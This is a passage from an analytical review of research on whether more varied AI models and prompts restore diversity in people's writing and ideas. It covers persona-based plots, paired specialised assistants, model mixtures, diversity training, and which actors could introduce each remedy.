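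Fortier and colleagues raise a different doubt, which also applies to training. If base models already favour certain answers, changes after pretraining may not be enough. ReDiPO's results are evidence against a strong version of this view, because answers from the base models made the assistants more varied. But those gains were measured against assistants whose answers had little variety, not people. A base model that usually compares time to a river can't supply many other metaphors unless prompted to.

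Both approaches may also make a model's output more varied without adding much variety to its ideas. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) tested them on feedback for student essays and on mathematics problems. Asking two recent models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for diversity lowered the average similarity of their output by 28 percent, and further training lowered it by 21 percent in smaller open models. The paper judges these gains limited and superficial. Among the acceptable outputs from the further-trained models, the mix of teaching approaches hardly changed. A tutor that suggests ten ways to rewrite a sentence will score well on variety, even if a teacher would sometimes ask the student a question instead.

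For now, prompting is the better first step because it requires no retraining and works immediately. Users don't have to do it themselves, since a provider can add instructions or reword requests behind the scenes, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. Changing the training makes most sense when a model has stopped responding to such instructions, or when the provider wants to improve quality and variety together, since the prompting studies mostly did not measure quality.

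## Whether more varied models restore variety among people

Better prompts and training can make a model's ideas more varied, but people's work becomes more varied only if different people use different ideas. Even if a model offers every user a wide range of ideas, most users could still end up with the same one.

### Five ideas and one favourite

Suppose an assistant shows every user the same five plots, all very different, and 80 percent of users pick the one about a lighthouse keeper. The chance that two users both pick it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Matches on the other four plots bring the total to between 65 and 68 percent, depending on how the remaining users choose. If the assistant instead gave each user one of the five plots at random, two users would match 20 percent of the time. Ten users would have 9 matching pairs on average, compared with at least 29 if they chose for themselves.

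A longer list would give each user more varied options, but it wouldn't make the choices across users more varied if 80 percent of them still picked the lighthouse keeper.

With random assignment, nearly two thirds of users would prefer the lighthouse keeper but get a different plot. Showing people different lists is a good compromise. If each user sees five random plots from a pool of 300, two users will pick the same plot only about 1 percent of the time, even if everyone has the same taste.

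Verbalized sampling avoids the problem only if the user or the software picks one answer at random. The problem would return in a chat product that displayed all the answers and let people choose.

### Stories from ten personas

In *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment with more varied AI ideas. They used an OpenAI model to create ten personas that differed in traits such as cultural background, favourite genre and thinking style. GPT-4o then wrote 30 plots in the style of each persona, all about an adventure on another planet. A plot in the style of Carlos, a Caribbean musician who loves comedy, was set on a planet made of jelly and inhabited by gummy bears. The plots in the style of Elena, a North American entrepreneur, were the least distinctive. In one, an astronaut finds alien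 ruins full of advanced technology.

Wan and Kalman recruited 100 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to write a story alone, with access to one plot, or with access to up to five. They drew each plot at random from the pool of 300. The control group, who wrote alone, was new, not taken from the earlier study. After excluding three people in the control group who admitted using other AI tools, they had 97 stories, split almost equally between the three groups.

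| Change in similarity compared with unaided writers (100-point scale) | Plots from ten personas | Doshi and Hauser's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| One AI idea | −0.49 (not significant) | +0.87 |
| Up to five AI ideas | −0.36 (not significant) | +0.72 |

The study is too small for the lack of a significant difference to prove that the groups were equally varied. But the standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of about −1.5 to +0.5 for one idea and −1.3 to +0.6 for five, which exclude increases as large as Doshi and Hauser's. About 88 percent of writers with access asked for at least one plot, the same share as in the earlier study, so lack of interest in the plots doesn't explain the result.

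The evidence that personas made stories *more* varied than unaided ones is weak. For writers with one plot, the difference was significant in an analysis of all pairs of stories (p = 0.02), but not in a more conservative analysis with one score per story (p = 0.06). Wan and Kalman calculate that they would have needed about 165 participants to detect differences of this size reliably.

Writers with up to five plots were about as varied as writers with one. We would expect this when people choose from different lists, since two people who each saw five random plots would rarely have one in common.

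The biggest gap in this evidence is that nobody rated the stories' quality. If writers ignored the gummy bears and made up their own plots, their stories would have stayed varied because the AI hadn't helped. The stories with AI ideas contained more descriptive and emotional words, but more than half of that difference is because they were about 10 percent longer.

The experiment also had no group that received ideas from one ordinary prompt, so the case for personas depends on a comparison with a study that used an older model. Personas weren't the only change, since GPT-4o wrote each persona's plots as a list and had instructions not to repeat itself. Plots from the same persona had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.91 when Wan and Kalman ran Doshi and Hauser's prompt 30 separate times. Some of the added variety may therefore come from asking for a list.

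### What changed between the preprint and the journal version

The journal version, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, came out in May 2026 and fixed two problems in the preprint. One was that Wan and Kalman had moved eight people who never asked for a plot into the control group. This partly undid the random assignment, because people who turn down help may write differently from those who accept it. The main result held when everyone stayed in their original group. The word counts are the same as in the preprint, so they still seem to use the preprint's groups.

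The preprint also gave an average similarity of only 0.20 between different personas' plots, which is hardly plausible because the encoder, ada-002, gives even unrelated texts high similarity scores. The journal version gives 0.83, close to the 0.87 for plots from the same persona. For seven of the ten personas, the two most similar plots had a similarity of 1.00, so the pool of 300 plots contained some near-duplicates.

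### Two assistants with different roles

In the writing experiment from *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, each participant wrote a creative essay and an argumentative one, with about five minutes for each, and the AI commented on their drafts. When a participant had two assistants, one focused on imagination and voice in the creative essay and the other on structure. In the argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence.

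| | No AI | One general assistant | Two specialized assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points between essays | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Quality compared with no AI (5-point scale) | – | +0.33 | +0.23 |

Essays written with one assistant were significantly more alike than unaided essays (p = 0.03), while those written with two were not (p = 0.95). But the direct comparison between one assistant and two fell just short of significance (p = 0.065), so the evidence that using two preserves more variety is only suggestive. Essay quality did not differ significantly between one assistant and two either.

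The experiment changed the number of models and their roles together, so we can't tell which mattered. A single model that played both roles would be simpler to provide and might work as well. Everyone with a pair also had the same two models and the same two roles, so different writers didn't get different sources. If the arrangement does preserve variety, it may be because writers respond differently to competing comments. Writers also felt overwhelmed or confused more often with two assistants than with one.

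Of the 419 participants recruited, only 247 passed the attention check and wrote two usable essays. Many of the others may have been bots.

### A mixture of models and personas

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* describes the most direct test so far of whether a more varied assistant leads to more varied work. Participants proposed explanations for strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one, or wrote stories of three to five sentences. Some had help from a single model, Qwen3, and others from a mixture of five models and many personas. The researchers collected 50 answers per task for each way of working, such as editing an AI draft or writing from AI ideas.

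The mixture led to more varied answers in most settings. How much quality or saved effort people gave up depended on the task and the kind of help. As in Wan and Kalman's experiment, several things changed at once, so the effect of personas can't be separated from the effect of using five models.

The researchers also tested how well they could predict the variety of people's answers in a setting they had left out of the analysis. A formula based on the share of people using the assistant had an average error of 0.031 on a diversity scale from 0 to 1. The error fell to 0.022 when they added how varied the assistant's answers were and how much they differed from people's. It fell to 0.016 when they also included how strongly the assistant influenced people in that way of working. This suggests that a model's variety carries over to its users, but how much depends on how they use it. The test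 covered only familiar tasks, so the formula may do worse on new ones.

In some settings, variety was highest when only part of the group used the assistant. If a share x of people use it, collective diversity is

(1 − x)² × D_unaided + x² × D_assisted + 2x(1 − x) × D_between,

where each D is an average difference between two answers. D_between compares an unaided answer with an assisted one. If D_unaided is 0.60, D_assisted is 0.55 and D_between is 0.65, diversity rises from 0.60 with no users to about 0.62 when a third of people use the assistant, then falls to 0.55 when everyone does. A small pilot could therefore suggest that an assistant increases variety even if giving it to everyone would reduce it. These adoption rates were simulated by combining answers from separate groups, though, and people who choose to use an assistant may differ from those who don't.

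### Training for variety hasn't been tested on writers

No published experiment appears to have given writers a model that was trained for diversity or prompted with verbalized sampling. These methods make model output more varied, but how much of that variety would carry over into people's work is unknown.

Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, came fairly close. Their system finds a model's usual answers to a request by sampling 12 of them, then steers the model away from that region. In creative tasks, the new answers were 85 percent farther from the centre of the usual ones. But the average distance between answers rose by only about a fifth, from 0.40 to 0.49. Steering everyone away from the usual answer doesn't guarantee variety, because they could all end up with the same new one.

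The 16 people in the study rated finished texts and didn't write with the system. Eleven said they would use the strongly steered version for most tasks, compared with three for the ordinary model. The participants also saw a map that marked the model's usual answers in yellow. Before hearing an explanation, six thought the yellow area showed the best answers, and only four interpreted it correctly. A tool meant to warn people about common ideas could therefore lead some of them towards those ideas.

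### Changing what people ask for

Users can also change their own requests. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini revise 1,375 student essays with three prompts. The first just asked it to improve the essay, the second asked for a stronger argument with counterarguments and better links between paragraphs, and the third let it rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored each essay on several features, and the researchers compared how much the scores varied.

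| Change in the variance of scores | "Improve this essay" | Specific instructions | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the parts connect | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |

Specific instructions reversed the narrowing for depth of argument on both essay topics, but all three prompts removed more than two thirds of the variance in how well an essay's parts connected. Inoshita and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI and isn't intrinsic to AI.

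The measure also can't show whether the essays' ideas became more alike. Two essays on the US electoral college could get different scores for depth while making the same argument, and GPT-5 mini might have added the same counterargument to hundreds of essays. No students took part in the revisions, so nobody could reject a change.

An assistant that asks questions instead of giving answers looks more promising. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people whose assistant asked them questions produced more varied ideas than people who got a one-shot answer. Their ideas were also more varied after the conversation than before it. Suggestions from an assistant narrowed people's ideas for uses of everyday objects, but not their ideas for products, perhaps because a product idea requires people to identify a real need for themselves.

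### Who would have to act

| Remedy | Who acts | Main cost | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model for variety | Developer | Retraining, possibly some quality | None found |
| Give users different personas or models | Platform | Extra computing, less predictable answers | Promising, but few |
| Provide two specialized assistants | Platform or user | More comments to read | One, suggestive |
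| Think first, or ask for questions | User | Time and effort | Several, mixed |
| Reward originality | Employer, teacher or contest organizer | Judging and prizes | Two trials, partial success |

Changes in how people use AI are the easiest to introduce but the hardest to rely on, since AI ideas raised writers' own ratings in Dong and Yakura's experiment. The evidence also conflicts on what to advise users. In that experiment, metaphors stayed varied when people supplied the ideas, but in the experiments with Qwen3, people who wrote from AI ideas produced more varied texts than people who had the AI write up their own ideas.

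Retraining would reach every user without any effort on their part, but a developer can't easily tell which users are working on the same task. A platform such as a petition website or a university's writing service often can, so it could give each user a different persona, model or list of ideas, and could start without waiting for a new model. It would need to avoid personas that don't suit the request, since someone who wants a serious story may not want gummy bears in it.

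The provider of a commercial chatbot has little reason to do this if users judge the chatbot only by their own results. A company that collects product ideas from its staff has a much stronger reason, because it benefits from variety across the whole set. It could assign different personas or models at random, keep a comparison group without AI, and check whether the best ideas improve.
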